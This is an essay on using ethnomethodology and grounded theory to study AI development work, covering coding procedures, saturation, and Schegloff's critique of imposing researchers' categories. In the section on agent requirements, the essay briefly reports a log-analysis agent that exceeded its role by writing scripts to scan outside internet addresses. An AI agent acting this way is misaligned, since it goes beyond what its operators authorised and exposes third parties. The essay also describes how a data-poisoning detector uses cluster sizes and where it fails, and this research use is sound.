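# Studying AI work with ethnomethodology and grounded theory, and the risk of imposing the researcher's categories

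## What are ethnomethodology and grounded theory, and why use them to study AI work?

Ethnomethodology and grounded theory are two traditions of qualitative research that began in American sociology. Ethnomethodology is the study of the methods people use to make their activities orderly and understandable to one another. Grounded theory is a method for building a theory from data, in which the researcher collects, labels and compares material at the same time. Their founding books, Harold Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology* and Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss's *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*, both came out in 1967. Researchers now use both traditions to study AI work. AI work here means building and evaluating models, labelling the data that go into them, and fitting the finished systems into other jobs, such as an administrator's or a doctor's.

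### What procedures and surveys leave out

Most of what outsiders know about AI work comes from documents and surveys, which can leave out much of what the work involves. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an insider's account of a university project that planned to let staff without technical training ask Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, about a staff development fund. The fund's transaction log would pass 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than the model could take in at once. One of the authors therefore wrote a script to join the records and summarise them in short files that Copilot could handle.

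The rest of the work was harder. A manager publicly questioned the author's job title, a senior leader insisted that the project cost nothing, and bureaucracy delayed it for months until a senior academic stepped in. Lee and colleagues call all this invisible labour, and it would not appear in a description of the chatbot or a count of its users. The account comes from one party to the dispute, and the manager would presumably tell it differently, but somebody had to write the script whoever was right.

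Written standards have a similar gap even where everyone cooperates. For *Agreements 'in the wild'* (2024), the sociologist Isak Engdahl followed a group from a company and several academic labs as it built a benchmark, a fixed dataset on which developers test and compare models. The group had standards for which daily activities to include, how to turn them into data and how to annotate the result, but these worked in practice only once people had reached agreements about them. (Engdahl calls this effort "alignment work", which is unrelated to the alignment of AI systems with human values.) Vom Lehn (2017), in *Ethnomethodology*, uses basketball to make the general point. People turn a ball game into basketball by playing it, which a rulebook cannot do for them, and they turn to the rules for purposes such as treating a move as a foul.

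Designers who miss this can build systems that nobody wants. Rawls (2008), in *Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, recounts a study by Christian Heath and Paul Luff of British doctors who refused to use an expensive computerised record system. The doctors' old paper entries were two or three lines long and gave the complaint, diagnosis and treatment. A doctor who put the patient's complaint in quotation marks, or wrote a trivial treatment under a serious complaint, was implicitly telling colleagues not to take the complaint at face value. The new records were more complete but left no room for these signals, so the doctors found them meaningless. The system's designers presumably knew that a record needs a complaint, a diagnosis and a treatment, but they didn't know how doctors read one.

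Surveys are limited in a different way, because the researcher has to choose the questions, and usually the possible answers, before meeting the respondents, and then collects reports of their work instead of observing it. Someone who spends the morning reformatting spreadsheets so that a chatbot can process them might tick "uses AI daily", or might not think of it as using AI at all. A survey is therefore a poor way to find out what an activity involves, although it is still a much better way to find out how many people do it.

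The usual alternative is ethnography, in which a researcher spends time in a setting, watches and talks to the people there, and describes what they do. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) is a recent ethnography of data work. Its lead author joined a project on the safety of Hindi language models as both a contributor and an observer, and the analysis draws on field notes and interviews. But ethnography leaves open what to do with the notes afterwards, and ethnomethodologists and grounded theorists disagree about that.

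### Ethnomethodology

Garfinkel studied at Harvard under Talcott Parsons, then the leading theorist of social order in American sociology, and came to think that sociologists were explaining social facts without first examining how people establish them. Ten Have (2005), in *The Notion of Member is the Heart of the Matter*, illustrates this with suicide statistics. Émile Durkheim, one of sociology's founders, took differences in suicide rates as given and explained them by how closely different groups bind their members together. An ethnomethodologist would look instead at how officials come to classify a particular sudden death as a suicide. Researchers can study AI in the same way. When two models have different error rates on a benchmark, researchers can watch how the labellers and engineers decided what would count as an error, rather than ask what caused the difference.

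Four terms come up constantly in this tradition, and three of them have misleading everyday meanings.

A *member* is someone competent in the language and practices of a setting, and so able to recognise what is going on there, though Garfinkel and his collaborator Harvey Sacks insisted that the word refers to the competence itself, a "mastery of natural language", and not to the person. For example, if a model suddenly gets every test question right, a visitor to the lab takes this as good news, while an experienced engineer immediately suspects that the test answers have leaked into the training data. In practice, it is difficult to decide how much of this competence a researcher needs. Crabtree (2026), in *How to Analyse Interviews*, holds that most adults already have what they need to follow an interview, though he grants that there are limits. For specialised trades, Garfinkel later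 asked researchers to become competent in the trade itself, which he called the unique adequacy requirement.

An *indexical expression* has a meaning that depends on the occasion of its use. "You" and "yesterday" are obvious examples, and Crabtree adds "donkey", which may refer to an animal or a fool. In a software team, "the model is broken" can mean that last night's training run crashed, that accuracy fell after a data update, or that customers are getting error messages. Colleagues looking at the same screen rarely need to ask which meaning is intended.

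Garfinkel claimed that more careful wording never fully cures this, because all expressions turn out on inspection to be indexical. Suppose a labelling guide contains the instruction to flag posts that attack a person. Someone asks whether sarcasm counts, so the guide's author adds a line about sarcasm, and the labellers then have to decide what is sarcastic. At some point everyone stops adding lines because the guide is good enough for the job. Ten Have describes this as a philosophical problem that people solve as a matter of course, and ethnomethodologists want to know how they do it.

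Garfinkel uses *accountability* in a sense close to intelligibility. People act so that others can recognise what they are doing, or can at least get an explanation if they ask. In ordinary English, and in most writing on AI policy, the word is about who takes the blame. Ten Have gives the example of a queue, where people show that they are queuing by where and how they stand, and can also answer the question "Are you in the queue?" Programmers do something similar when they switch off a failing automatic test and leave the note "flaky, will fix Monday". The note lets colleagues recognise a temporary repair, which they might otherwise have taken for carelessness or concealment. For Garfinkel, making an act recognisable is part of doing it, not a commentary added later.

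*Indifference* is a rule that researchers set aside any prior view of how the work should be done. It doesn't mean that they don't care. Suppose a labeller has stopped consulting the guide and gives each image the same label as the last one like it. An auditor would record a breach of procedure, but an ethnomethodologist would ask how the labeller sees that two images are alike, and what happens when a colleague disagrees. If the colleague calls the label a mistake, the researcher includes the mistake in the description, because someone in the setting treated it as one. Ten Have applies the same attitude to social science, arguing that ethnomethodologists can study how survey researchers produce their facts without judging whether the survey was good.

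### Grounded theory

Grounded theory came out of a study that Glaser and Strauss did in hospitals in the early 1960s, on how staff, patients and families dealt with dying. They published the results in 1965 as *Awareness of Dying*. Their central concept was the "awareness context", meaning who in a situation knows that the patient is dying, and who knows that the others know. The patient may have no idea, or may suspect, or patient and nurse may both know but pretend not to. Glaser and Strauss used the concept to explain differences in how people on the wards talked and behaved, and they did not take it from an existing theory of death or of hospitals.

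In their 1967 book, Glaser and Strauss defended working in this order. Sociologists writing about method at the time were mostly concerned with getting accurate facts to test theories more rigorously, and Glaser and Strauss thought this neglected where the theories came from. A researcher who takes a ready-made theory into the field can find that the data support it or fail to support it, but has little chance of finding that it was about the wrong thing. For example, a researcher might give hospital nurses a questionnaire about their trust in an AI system that warns of infections. The researcher could measure trust well even if it hardly matters on that ward and the nurses are mainly concerned with how to record their reasons for overriding a warning.

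Glaser and Strauss wanted researchers to start with what people in the setting are dealing with and build concepts from there. The main tool is constant comparison, which Glaser (1965) had set out in *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis*. The researcher compares each new incident with earlier ones in the same category and revises the category as differences appear. The resulting theory should fit the situation, make sense to laypeople as well as sociologists, and allow predictions.

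Grounded theory was only a partial break with theory-testing. Glaser and Strauss wrote in their preface that they took "special pains not to divorce those two activities", generating theory and verifying it. They objected to the balance between the two. Glaser had a background in positivism, which stresses systematic procedure, while Strauss came from symbolic interactionism, a school of sociology that studies how people create shared meanings as they interact. They later disagreed about how to code data.

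### A theory or a description

A grounded theorist tries to build a general theory out of concepts, while an ethnomethodologist tries to describe how people carry out a particular activity. Suppose both sit in a meeting where one engineer says that the model is broken and another replies, "Broken, or the eval again?" The grounded theorist might label this "locating the fault", compare it with a dispute between a labelling firm and its client, and work towards a theory of how organisations assign responsibility when AI systems fail. The ethnomethodologist would describe how the two engineers settled what the problem was, in enough detail for an outsider to follow. For example, the second engineer hears "broken" as possibly a complaint about the evaluation software, shows with "again" that this has happened before, and prompts the first engineer to say which it is.

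Two doctoral theses from 2025 show a similar difference. For *Pixels and Weights* (2025), Engdahl studied computer vision laboratories, where researchers build systems that process images. He works in the interactionist tradition that Strauss belonged to and aims to develop concepts, though he does not present the thesis as a grounded theory. One concept is "social license", the way researchers coordinate expertise and effort when they rebuild somebody else's model for local use. He also takes the concept of the awareness context from the study of dying patients and applies it to researchers who have to make sense together of models whose workings they cannot fully see. For *AI at Work* (2025), Saha worked alongside data scientists at a company in Manchester and a university laboratory in Liverpool, and did some of the technical work himself. Saha, who has a background in both computer science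 and sociology, writes that studies of algorithms often concentrate on abstract topics such as opacity. He aims to describe the technical work so that outsiders can follow it, without losing what matters to the people who do it.

Ethnomethodologists have an argument for stopping at description. Rawls takes the example of skilled iron workers, who see within fractions of a second that a block of molten iron does not look right and change the settings of the rollers. An observer may call this a routine, but that label does not explain how the workers recognise when the routine is the right one, which is most of the skill. The same is true of saying that a data scientist "cleans the data". Many organisation researchers reply that something observed once cannot establish a pattern. Rawls reports that critics of Julian Orr's admired study of repair technicians faulted him for saying too little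 about the technicians' organisation. She thinks this criticism forces on Orr the theories his work challenges. That seems right as a defence of Orr, but it does little to help a reader who wants to know whether technicians elsewhere work the same way. A concept such as the awareness context at least gives that reader something to try out in other settings.

Both traditions claim to start from the setting, so both have reason to worry about theoretical imperialism, which means describing people's activities in the researcher's terms without regard for the people's own. Grounded theorists guard against this by drawing categories from the data and revising them continually. Ethnomethodologists doubt that this is enough, since the categories are still the researcher's. Crabtree would have the analyst look for topics that the speakers themselves raise and develop. But ten Have concedes that ethnomethodologists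 must rely on their own knowledge as members to understand anything, and that they can reduce their unthinking use of it but not eliminate it.

The Hindi safety project shows how hard it can be to say where a category came from. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* reports that care, justice and participation emerged as recurring themes in the first analysis. The researchers then refined these themes using feminist scholarship on care and repair, and showed a draft to Tattle, the organisation whose practice they were describing. A grounded theorist would ask whether "care" fits the incidents in the field notes, including the awkward ones. An ethnomethodologist would ask whether anyone on the project was concerned with care, in whatever words they used, while deciding what to do with a particular piece of Hindi text.

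## How do constant comparison and repeated coding turn field notes into a theory?

In 1965, Glaser set out constant comparison, a method in which the researcher codes field notes (attaches a short label to each piece of data) and analyses them at the same time. Sociologists of the period usually handled field notes in one of two ways. Those who wanted to test a hypothesis coded all the relevant data first and then assembled the results as evidence, while those who wanted new ideas mostly found coding a burden, so they read through their notes and wrote down what occurred to them. Glaser wanted to combine the first group's explicit coding with the second group's freedom to keep revising their ideas. He divided the work into four stages, with the earlier ones continuing alongside the later ones until the analysis ends.

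### The four stages

Glaser's examples come from the hospital study of dying patients. In the first stage, *comparing incidents*, the researcher codes each incident under every category it seems to fit. A category is a more general concept that covers several incidents. For example, nurses talking about patients who might die made remarks such as "He was so young" and "She had a full life". Glaser and Strauss grouped these under "social loss", meaning how much the nurse thought the patient's family, occupation or society would lose if the patient died. The basic rule is that before adding another incident to social loss, the researcher compares it with the incidents already there, usually from memory.

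These comparisons soon showed that nurses saw some patients as a high loss and others as a low one, and that high-loss patients tended to get more care. Nurses could see a patient's age at once but learned about education or marriage only later, so their estimate of the loss could change. Glaser calls features like these the properties of a category, and a researcher could not find them from the remark "He was so young" alone.

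After coding three or four incidents in a category, the researcher usually starts having ideas about it while reading the next one. Glaser's second rule is to stop coding at that point and write a memo, a private note that follows the idea as far as the data allow. The researcher has no daily quota, and might code twenty pages in half an hour and then spend hours on a single page.

In the second stage, *integrating categories and their properties*, the researcher compares each new incident with what is already known about the category. Once Glaser and Strauss knew that nurses kept recalculating social loss, they could ask what affected the recalculation, and they found that education mattered most when the patient was middle-aged. They also began to connect categories. Nurses weighed up the losses in a kind of story about each dying patient, and these stories were linked to how they kept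 their composure when, for example, a mother of two was dying. Glaser thought that terms taken from the setting, such as the nurses' word "composure", tend to name the behaviour that needs explaining, while the researcher's terms, such as "social loss", tend to be the explanations.

The third stage is *delimiting the theory*. New incidents now change the theory less, and the researcher drops categories that don't matter and replaces several narrow ones with a broader one. For example, nurses told each other that a patient would have had brain damage if he had lived, or would have been in unbearable pain. Glaser and Strauss grouped these remarks as "loss rationales", reasons why the patient was better off dead. They also saw that the theory might apply beyond dying patients, to how professionals of any kind divide their services among clients they value differently.

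Categories also reach saturation, the point at which new data add nothing to them. Once Glaser and Strauss had established that nurses started from a patient's age when judging how great a loss the death was, they stopped coding incidents that merely showed this again. They still coded exceptions, such as an 85-year-old woman whose death the nurses considered a great loss because her "wonderful personality" outweighed her age. For the same reason, when a new category turns up after hundreds of pages, Glaser advises coding for it from there on and going back over the old pages only if the category is central and still unsaturated at the end.

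The last stage, *writing the theory*, mostly consists of collecting the memos on each category, which become the sections of the paper. A reader can turn the result into a proposition, for instance that nurses tend to give more attention to patients whose death they consider a high social loss. Glaser says the method only suggests such propositions and that testing them is a separate job. Once a category is saturated, the researcher skips incidents that add nothing new, so counting the coded incidents can't show how common something was. Glaser also did not expect two researchers with the same notes to arrive at the same theory.

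### Coding in passes

Most recent studies of AI work that use grounded theory follow the version in Charmaz's *Constructing Grounded Theory* (2006). Charmaz learned the method in Glaser's seminars and wrote her dissertation under Strauss. She says much more about coding than Glaser does in his paper.

In the first pass, called initial coding, the researcher goes quickly through the data, often line by line, and gives each line or incident a short label that stays close to what happened. Charmaz prefers labels with a verb in them, such as "avoiding disclosure", because a noun like "disclosure" turns something a person did into a topic. The researcher can revise labels later. In one interview, a woman with lupus described how her daughter had heard from a neighbour that her mother had been in bed for days. Charmaz first coded this as "receiving news indirectly", then changed it to "receiving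 second-hand news" because the first wording didn't convey the daughter's anger. Sometimes the best label is one of the participants' own expressions, which grounded theorists call an in vivo code.

Coding every line is slow, but it makes researchers less likely to find only what they expected. One of Charmaz's students, who had become paraplegic after a car hit his bicycle, interviewed ten people about adapting to disability. They told him stories of courage and hope, but he wrote an analysis full of grief and anger. Charmaz thinks he might have noticed the mismatch before he handed in the paper if he had coded the interviews line by line.

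In the second pass, called focused coding, the researcher picks the most frequent or most telling initial codes and applies them to much more of the data. Charmaz once watched a woman explain, in front of her husband, that he could no longer lecture because of his speech problems. From scenes like this she developed the code "identifying moment", a brief exchange in which someone tells an ill person who they have become. Years later, an assistant in a care home pointed out a resident to her as "one of the smart ones". The resident looked proud, and six people in wheelchairs along the wall lowered their heads. Charmaz had started with moments that hurt people, and cases like this one led her to widen the category.

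A third pass, theoretical coding, relates the categories to one another. The plan for a current study, *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), lists all three passes in this order, with comparison and memo-writing throughout. Versions of grounded theory differ mainly on how much ready-made structure a researcher should bring to the last pass.

### Why analysis starts before the interviews end

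Coding early lets the researcher do theoretical sampling, which means choosing what data to collect next to fill gaps in the developing theory. Charmaz's best example is Jane Hood's study of married women who went back to work. Hood had expected to write about the women's self-image and friendships, so she began by interviewing only wives. Her early analysis suggested that a wife's bargaining power at home depended on whether her husband thought the family needed her income, so she went back to interview the husbands. Some said that their wives could quit whenever they liked and called the money "icing on the cake". Others did not know how they would manage without it. One wife's pay covered the entire mortgage, yet her husband still considered himself the provider, so the size of the income alone did not determine how a husband saw it. If Hood had finished collecting data before she started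 coding, she would have had no interviews with husbands.

Theoretical sampling means collecting more data to develop a category, not to make the sample representative. Recruiting more women because a study has too few may be sensible, but it is theoretical sampling only if the researcher needs their accounts for that purpose. The researcher does not always need new people. If an important process first appears in the fifteenth interview, Charmaz would go back to earlier participants and ask whether it happened to them too.

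In *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) used the full procedure to develop a theory of how software teams decide what an AI agent should do. An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to act for a user. They interviewed 36 practitioners in three rounds. After each round, they looked for gaps in their categories and recruited people whose role, industry or type of organisation seemed likely to fill them. They considered the categories saturated because the last 11 interviews had added no new property or relationship.

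The analysis produced seven categories, which Cannavale and colleagues recombined into a loop in which a team scopes the need, builds the agent, evaluates how it behaves, and discovers requirements that nobody had written down. In one case, an agent for analysing logs took its "analyst" role too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside internet addresses, so a participant proposed rewriting its instructions. Teams move from one phase to the next because of four tensions, including one between the agent's builders and the client who has to accept it. The paper also keeps a case that fits the loop poorly, a participant on a small project whose first requirements were "pretty spot on", so the team hardly needed the loop.

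This is a theory in Glaser's sense, because it connects the categories and explains the movement between them. The interviewers may have shaped part of it, though. They took participants through scoping, analysis and validation, the traditional steps of requirements work, so the answers were very likely to include a scoping phase and an evaluation phase. The discovery phase is more convincing as a finding, since nothing in those steps would lead a participant to describe an agent's failure as the source of a new requirement.

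### Wolf and Paine's study of AI software teams

An older study shows the coding more closely, because it quotes developers at enough length for readers to try it themselves. In *Sensemaking Practices in the Everyday Work of AI/ML Software Engineering*, Wolf and Paine (2020) draw on fieldwork at a large technology company they call TechCorp. The fieldwork began in autumn 2017, years before developers could paste error messages into a chatbot. Wolf and Paine wanted to know how developers on AI projects make sense of situations that puzzle them, which the organisational scholar Karl Weick calls sensemaking.

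The material comes from four projects. Alpha, with 72 informants, was building a system to help IT architects design infrastructure, and Gamma, with 8, was building one to help data scientists improve their models. Both ran for about a year or more, and the researchers observed the work and interviewed people. The other two were short interview studies. In Beta, 13 machine-learning developers described their work and tried out the interface of an AI toolkit, and in Delta, 30 people described their work on language-processing projects.

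Wolf and Paine first coded their data into three intermediate themes: ambiguity (what is that?), surprise (this isn't what I expected) and uncertainty (I'm unsure). They then organised their findings into three groups, based on what developers have to make sense of.

The first is the technical environment, which is the algorithms and software libraries a project uses. The second is the "model ecosystem." Developers often build on models that someone else trained, and they have to find out what those models can do and what data went into them. When one model feeds another, they also have to work out which one made a mistake. The third is the business context. A client in facilities management, for instance, refused to change its existing processes, so the developers had to learn them in detail before building anything to fit them. On Alpha, users asked whether the system was using the latest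 version of a company database, and the team discovered that the database had no regular update schedule.

In *Making sense of AI systems development*, Dolata and Crowston later studied projects that IBM carried out with client companies. They found people struggling to work out what the technology, the project, the context and the data meant. These puzzles overlap considerably with Wolf and Paine's list, so they are probably not limited to the four TechCorp projects.

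### Coding two incidents step by step

Two incidents from the Beta interviews show how the procedure works. The codes, memo and category that follow are illustrations, not Wolf and Paine's own.

Xavier had just joined a team and was trying to run a teammate's code on his own machine, but he kept getting errors. Both of them used Keras, an open-source library for building neural networks, so neither could see what was wrong. He searched online forums and spent several days trying everything he could think of. Eventually he complained in the room he shared with other developers. A colleague asked which version of Keras he was using, because the newest release had caused "a lot of portability issues", and that turned out to be the problem.

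Frank was looking at the interface of a toolkit that checks training data for "poison", data that someone has deliberately tampered with. The toolkit sorts a neural network's internal responses to the data into clusters. If one cluster is much smaller than the other, it probably contains the tampered data. Frank could see that cluster size was the indicator, but he asked "how are you guys computing these cluster sizes?" and wanted to know the rule for calling a cluster big or small.

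| Incident | What happened | First code |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier | Gets errors from a teammate's code | Inheriting code that fails |
| Xavier | Is puzzled because both use Keras | Taking a shared name for a shared setup |
| Xavier | Searches forums and tries things for days | Searching without a lead |
| Xavier | Hears a colleague ask about the version | Getting the right question from someone else |
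| Frank | Sees that cluster size is the indicator | Accepting the general idea |
| Frank | Asks how the toolkit computes the sizes | Asking for a missing detail |
| Frank | Asks what counts as big or small | Asking for a missing detail |

In both incidents, a man starts with a name that is correct ("Keras", "cluster size") but gives him too little information to go on. So "taking a shared name for a shared setup" and "accepting the general idea" can merge into one code, "working from the name". The code has to be narrower than "lacking information", which would fit nearly everything in the study. Wolf and Paine make the related observation that developers need to understand an algorithm at different levels of detail.

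The comparison also splits a code. "Asking for a missing detail" fits Frank, who could say at once what he needed, but not Xavier, who for several days had no idea which detail was missing. Once his colleague gave him a question, the answer was easy to look up. Xavier's case therefore needs a separate code, "not knowing which detail is missing". Splits like this are common in published work. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that some users of companion chatbots spoke of a bot's "death" as reversible, while others meant that the bot was gone for good.

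At this point Glaser's second rule applies, and the researcher stops to write a memo:

The names "Keras" and "cluster size" are both correct, but they don't go far enough. Frank asks what is underneath before anything has gone wrong, while Xavier gets there only after days of errors, and with help. Sharing the name may have made this worse for Xavier, since he and his teammate seem to have ruled out the library because they both used it. But the difference between Frank and Xavier may come from the interviews, because Frank was thinking aloud in front of an interviewer, which invites questions, and Xavier was telling a story whose ending he already knew.

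The revised category might be "getting below the name", defined as finding the detail that a correct but general name leaves out. It has three properties so far: what sets off the search (an error, or the need to judge a result), whether the person can say what is missing, and who supplies the missing detail. The memo also contains a hypothesis that the search takes longer when colleagues use the same name for something and so do not check what it leaves out, though two incidents can only suggest this.

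A third developer, Laverne, falls outside the category "getting below the name". She asked what the same toolkit would do if a dataset contained as much poison as clean data. The clusters would then be about the same size, so she concluded that the toolkit would not flag anything. She already understands the indicator and is looking for a case in which it fails. Stretching the category to include her would make it mean little more than asking a good question, so it is better to start another, "looking for where it fails". Georgia belongs there too, because she wanted the toolkit's makers to state which conditions they had tested it under.

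The researcher also uses the memo to choose the next case. If sharing a name delayed Xavier, then someone running a stranger's code from the internet should check the version early, having no reason to assume a common setup. If that person also loses several days, that would count against the hypothesis. To address the worry about the interviews, the researcher should also watch someone use the poison detector on their own data, with no interviewer there to hear the questions. A researcher doing this in 2026 would also want to study a developer who gives the error to a coding assistant. The assistant might ask about versions within a minute, or it might confidently suggest a different cause.

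### Where the procedure goes wrong

Many studies stop at a list of themes, but a theory should also explain how the themes are connected and when one leads to another. Wolf and Paine's three findings are closer to a list. They establish that developers have to make sense of libraries, models and clients, but they don't explain when, for example, a puzzle about a model becomes a problem with the client. Wolf and Paine call the work "preliminary", describe their techniques only as "similar to" those of grounded theory, and say that their eventual goal is an account of sensemaking as a process. They also describe no theoretical sampling. A year later, *Towards "Explorable" AI* (Wolf, 2021) went a step further for developers using the interface of a new AI method. It proposed the concept of "explorability" as a way to think about designing such systems.

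Codes can also be too general to be useful. At one of Charmaz's workshops, everyone coded the same notes about professionals in a clinic, and one participant labelled almost every line "stress". The clinic may have been stressful, but the label made every incident look the same, so comparing them revealed nothing. The code "lacking information" would have had the same effect in the worked example.

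Saturation causes more trouble, because researchers often take it to mean that they keep hearing the same things. Charmaz warns against this. A researcher who asks obese women whether they experience stigma may hear "yes" every time and declare the category saturated without having begun to ask what the stigma consists of. *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) reports saturation in the third round of interviews, when only recurring themes such as empathy and the value of diverse perspectives were still coming up. The study may have reached saturation, or people in AI development may readily agree that empathy is a good thing. To tell which, the reader would need to know whether the later interviews had stopped adding anything about what empathy does in a team. Cannavale and colleagues' criterion is better because it refers to properties and relationships and includes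 a number.

*Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026), a study of how programmers keep their work moving, claims saturation only for its core topics and grants that more interviews might turn up new categories outside them. Ian Dey, whom Charmaz discusses, would drop the word "saturation" altogether. He argues that grounded theorists stop before they have coded all their data, so they are guessing that the rest would add nothing and should claim only "theoretical sufficiency". He seems to be right, since even Glaser tells researchers to skip incidents that add nothing new, which they have to judge at a glance.

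Some researchers use the name of the method without much of the procedure. Charmaz complained in 2006 that many published studies cited grounded theory but bore little resemblance to it. Stol, Ralph and Fitzgerald (2016), in *Grounded theory in software engineering research*, found the same in their own field and called it "method slurring", which means using an arbitrary few of the practices. Hoda (2021), in *Socio-Technical Grounded Theory*, reports that the 2016 review covered 20 years of studies and that only 15% of them gave a detailed account of the research. Readers of the other 85% have little chance of finding out whether a category changed when a case didn't fit it.

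Even a researcher who does all of this properly can end up with categories that the people in the study never used. Wolf and Paine ask at the end of their paper whether labels such as "AI/ML model ecosystem" would feel true to life to the developers. Xavier, for example, had described his trouble as a problem with Keras.

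## What is theoretical imperialism, and is the charge fair?

Wolf and Paine at least asked whether their labels would feel true to life to the developers. Schegloff (1997), in *Whose text?*, complained that many academics give people's own terms no guaranteed place, and called this "a kind of theoretical imperialism". He compared it to saying that Columbus discovered America, as if nobody had been living there.

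Emanuel Schegloff helped found conversation analysis, an offshoot of ethnomethodology whose practitioners record talk and study how each turn responds to the one before. He accused critical discourse analysis, in which researchers examine how language helps to maintain inequality and domination, of "theoretical imperialism". Carlin and Kim have since used the phrase against later versions of grounded theory.

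In the 1970s, many sociologists accused doctors of imperialism, meaning that doctors were extending their authority over more and more of life. Philip Strong, a medical sociologist, replied in 1979 that sociology is a profession too, with its own imperial ambitions and opportunities. He called this "sociological imperialism" and thought sociologists were most likely to exaggerate when their political sympathies matched their professional enthusiasm. Schegloff's later charge is similar, but it concerns how to choose a description rather than a profession's interests, so it would apply even to a scholar with no ambitions.

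### Schegloff's argument

The argument starts from the fact that any person or setting has many true descriptions. Schegloff's wife is a woman, but she is also a Californian, Jewish, a mediator and a former weaver. The talk that became his paper took place at an academic conference, in the American Midwest, in a hotel and in his wife's absence. So an analyst can't justify calling someone a woman just by saying that she is one, because the same reasoning would justify calling Schegloff's wife a former weaver.

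Schegloff took this point from Sacks. As he explains in *Reflections on Talk and Social Structure* (1991), some sets of categories, such as the positions on a baseball team, apply only to certain groups, while others, such as sex and age, apply to everyone. Because at least two sets apply to everyone, each person always has more than one correct label.

The analyst therefore needs some other reason for choosing. One option is to pick whichever descriptions produce reliable findings or fit a good theory. Schegloff calls this "positivistic", and he thinks the term covers much politically critical scholarship, because critics too can apply a category without checking whether it mattered to the people they are describing.

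Schegloff's own solution relies on the fact that people in a conversation also have to work out what is going on. At any moment they act on some of the true descriptions and ignore the rest. For example, two engineers who are also neighbours may discuss a failed training run as engineers and a broken fence as neighbours. What each says next depends on how they understood what came before, so these understandings help to produce the conversation. Schegloff concludes that the descriptions people act on have a "prima facie claim to being privileged" when someone else tries to understand the event. The usual term for them is *participants' orientation*, which means what matters to the people in a situation at that moment, as shown by what they say and do.

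The conclusion is convincing if the aim is to explain how a conversation unfolded. It is weaker for other questions, because something can affect an event without anyone there acting on it. Suppose a job applicant gets an interview because software ranked her highly, but neither she nor the interviewer hears about the ranking. A recording of the interview would contain no sign of the ranking.

Schegloff doesn't deny this. In *Reflections*, he says class, gender and power may well matter on a particular occasion, but the difficulty is showing it from the details of the talk. And "prima facie" means the analyst should give priority to the participants' concerns, which leaves room for other concerns.

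### Marsha and Tony

Schegloff's main example is a short telephone call. Marsha and Tony are separated or divorced. Their teenage son Joey lives with Tony in northern California and has been staying with Marsha in the south. Joey was supposed to drive home that day, so Tony rings to ask when Joey left. Nobody had told Tony before the call that someone had ripped the top off Joey's car outside Marsha's house, or that Joey was flying home on standby instead.

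Tony wants to know what will happen to the car, and over the next few seconds he and Marsha talk over each other three times. Marsha begins "His friend" and stops while Tony is speaking. She tries again and gets as far as "his friend Stee-" before stopping as Tony says that it really makes him mad. The third time, Tony says "Poor Joey" while Marsha is talking, and both finish what they are saying.

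This exchange is easy to read as male power, and Schegloff sets out that reading himself. A man talks over a woman, she gives way twice, and when she holds her ground he doesn't give way either. Schegloff jokes that one could almost see in it why the couple no longer live together.

His own reading goes through the call one step at a time:

1. Tony asks whether Joey is going to "go down and pick it up later". At this point the question is complete, so Marsha reasonably begins an answer ("His friend").
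2. At almost the same moment, Tony adds "well that's awful". He isn't interrupting in the ordinary sense, because he starts too early to be reacting to what she says. But Marsha now has two things to respond to, a question about the car and an assessment of what happened to it.
3. People in this position usually deal with the most recent thing first. Marsha says "yeh" to the assessment and then goes back to her answer ("his friend Stee-").
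4. The "yeh" is too weak. Anita Pomerantz, another conversation analyst, had found that agreeing with an assessment often takes a stronger assessment, and that people can hear a bare "yeh" as close to disagreement. They then tend to repeat their view more forcefully. Tony does this with "That really makes me mad", which is both stronger and more personal than "awful".
5. Marsha drops her answer again and says "Oh it's disgusting". She adds that she has told the kids she knows at a drug coalition that she wants the top back, which suggests that she was already angry before Tony pressed her.
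6. With the agreement settled, she gives her answer at the third attempt. Joey's friends Steve and Brian are driving up when school finishes, and Joey will come back down with them.

The evidence for this reading is in the call itself. Marsha uses the words "his friend" all three times, so the two fragments were evidently attempts at the answer she eventually gives. Tony's stronger second assessment shows what he thought of her "yeh", and her "disgusting" shows that she understood what he wanted. When someone in the audience asked Schegloff whether other interpretations were possible, he said they undoubtedly were, but a serious rival would need the same kind of evidence.

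Schegloff has shown that the male-power reading left out most of what Marsha and Tony were doing. It included who stopped talking but not why they stopped. But he has not shown that gender made no difference. Tony may hold out for a warmer response because he is used to getting one, and Marsha may supply it because people expect women to be sympathetic. A researcher would need many calls, with men and women in both positions, to find out whether men press for agreement more often or women give way more easily.

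The male-power reading is also an easy target. Schegloff admits that more sophisticated versions exist, but he doesn't discuss a single published one.

He does leave room for critical analysis, provided it comes second. He draws a comparison with the critic Malcolm Cowley, who taught a course on French Symbolist poetry and lectured for several weeks on the French bourgeoisie before realising that his students could not read the poems. An analyst should likewise establish what happened in a conversation before asking about its politics. The political account should then "at least be compatible with" what demonstrably mattered to the people involved. That is a fairly modest requirement, since many political accounts would be compatible with the call.

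Schegloff gives a second example to show that an analyst can meet the requirement. Two couples are having dinner. Shane asks for the butter, and while he helps himself, Nancy and Vivian each ask for some too. He jokingly refuses them both and adds "Ladies last". Schegloff suggests that Shane faced two conflicting rules of etiquette, "first come, first served" and "ladies first", and reversed the second to excuse himself. Gender therefore mattered to the people at the table at that moment, although passing the butter has no obvious connection to gender.

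This case looks easier than most because it contains the word "ladies". Schegloff thinks people can show an orientation to gender without naming it. *Is 'woman' always relevantly gendered?* examines a single recorded interaction and finds that a speaker can also use the word "woman" when gender is not what chiefly matters. An analyst therefore can't identify orientations to gender just by searching a transcript for gendered words.

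### Wetherell's objection

In *Positioning and interpretative repertoires*, Wetherell (1998) replied with a recording of her own. In it, her colleague Nigel Edley interviews three boys aged 17 and 18 at a private school in Britain, and asks one of them, Aaron, about "going with four people in one night". As the boys talk, they describe Aaron as drunk, lucky, having a good weekend and "on the moral low ground".

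Wetherell follows these descriptions turn by turn and finds that the boys take them up and drop them as the conversation requires. She agrees with Schegloff on this point and criticises post-structuralist writers such as Chantal Mouffe, who treat people's identities as the product of the discourses around them and rarely look at actual conversations.

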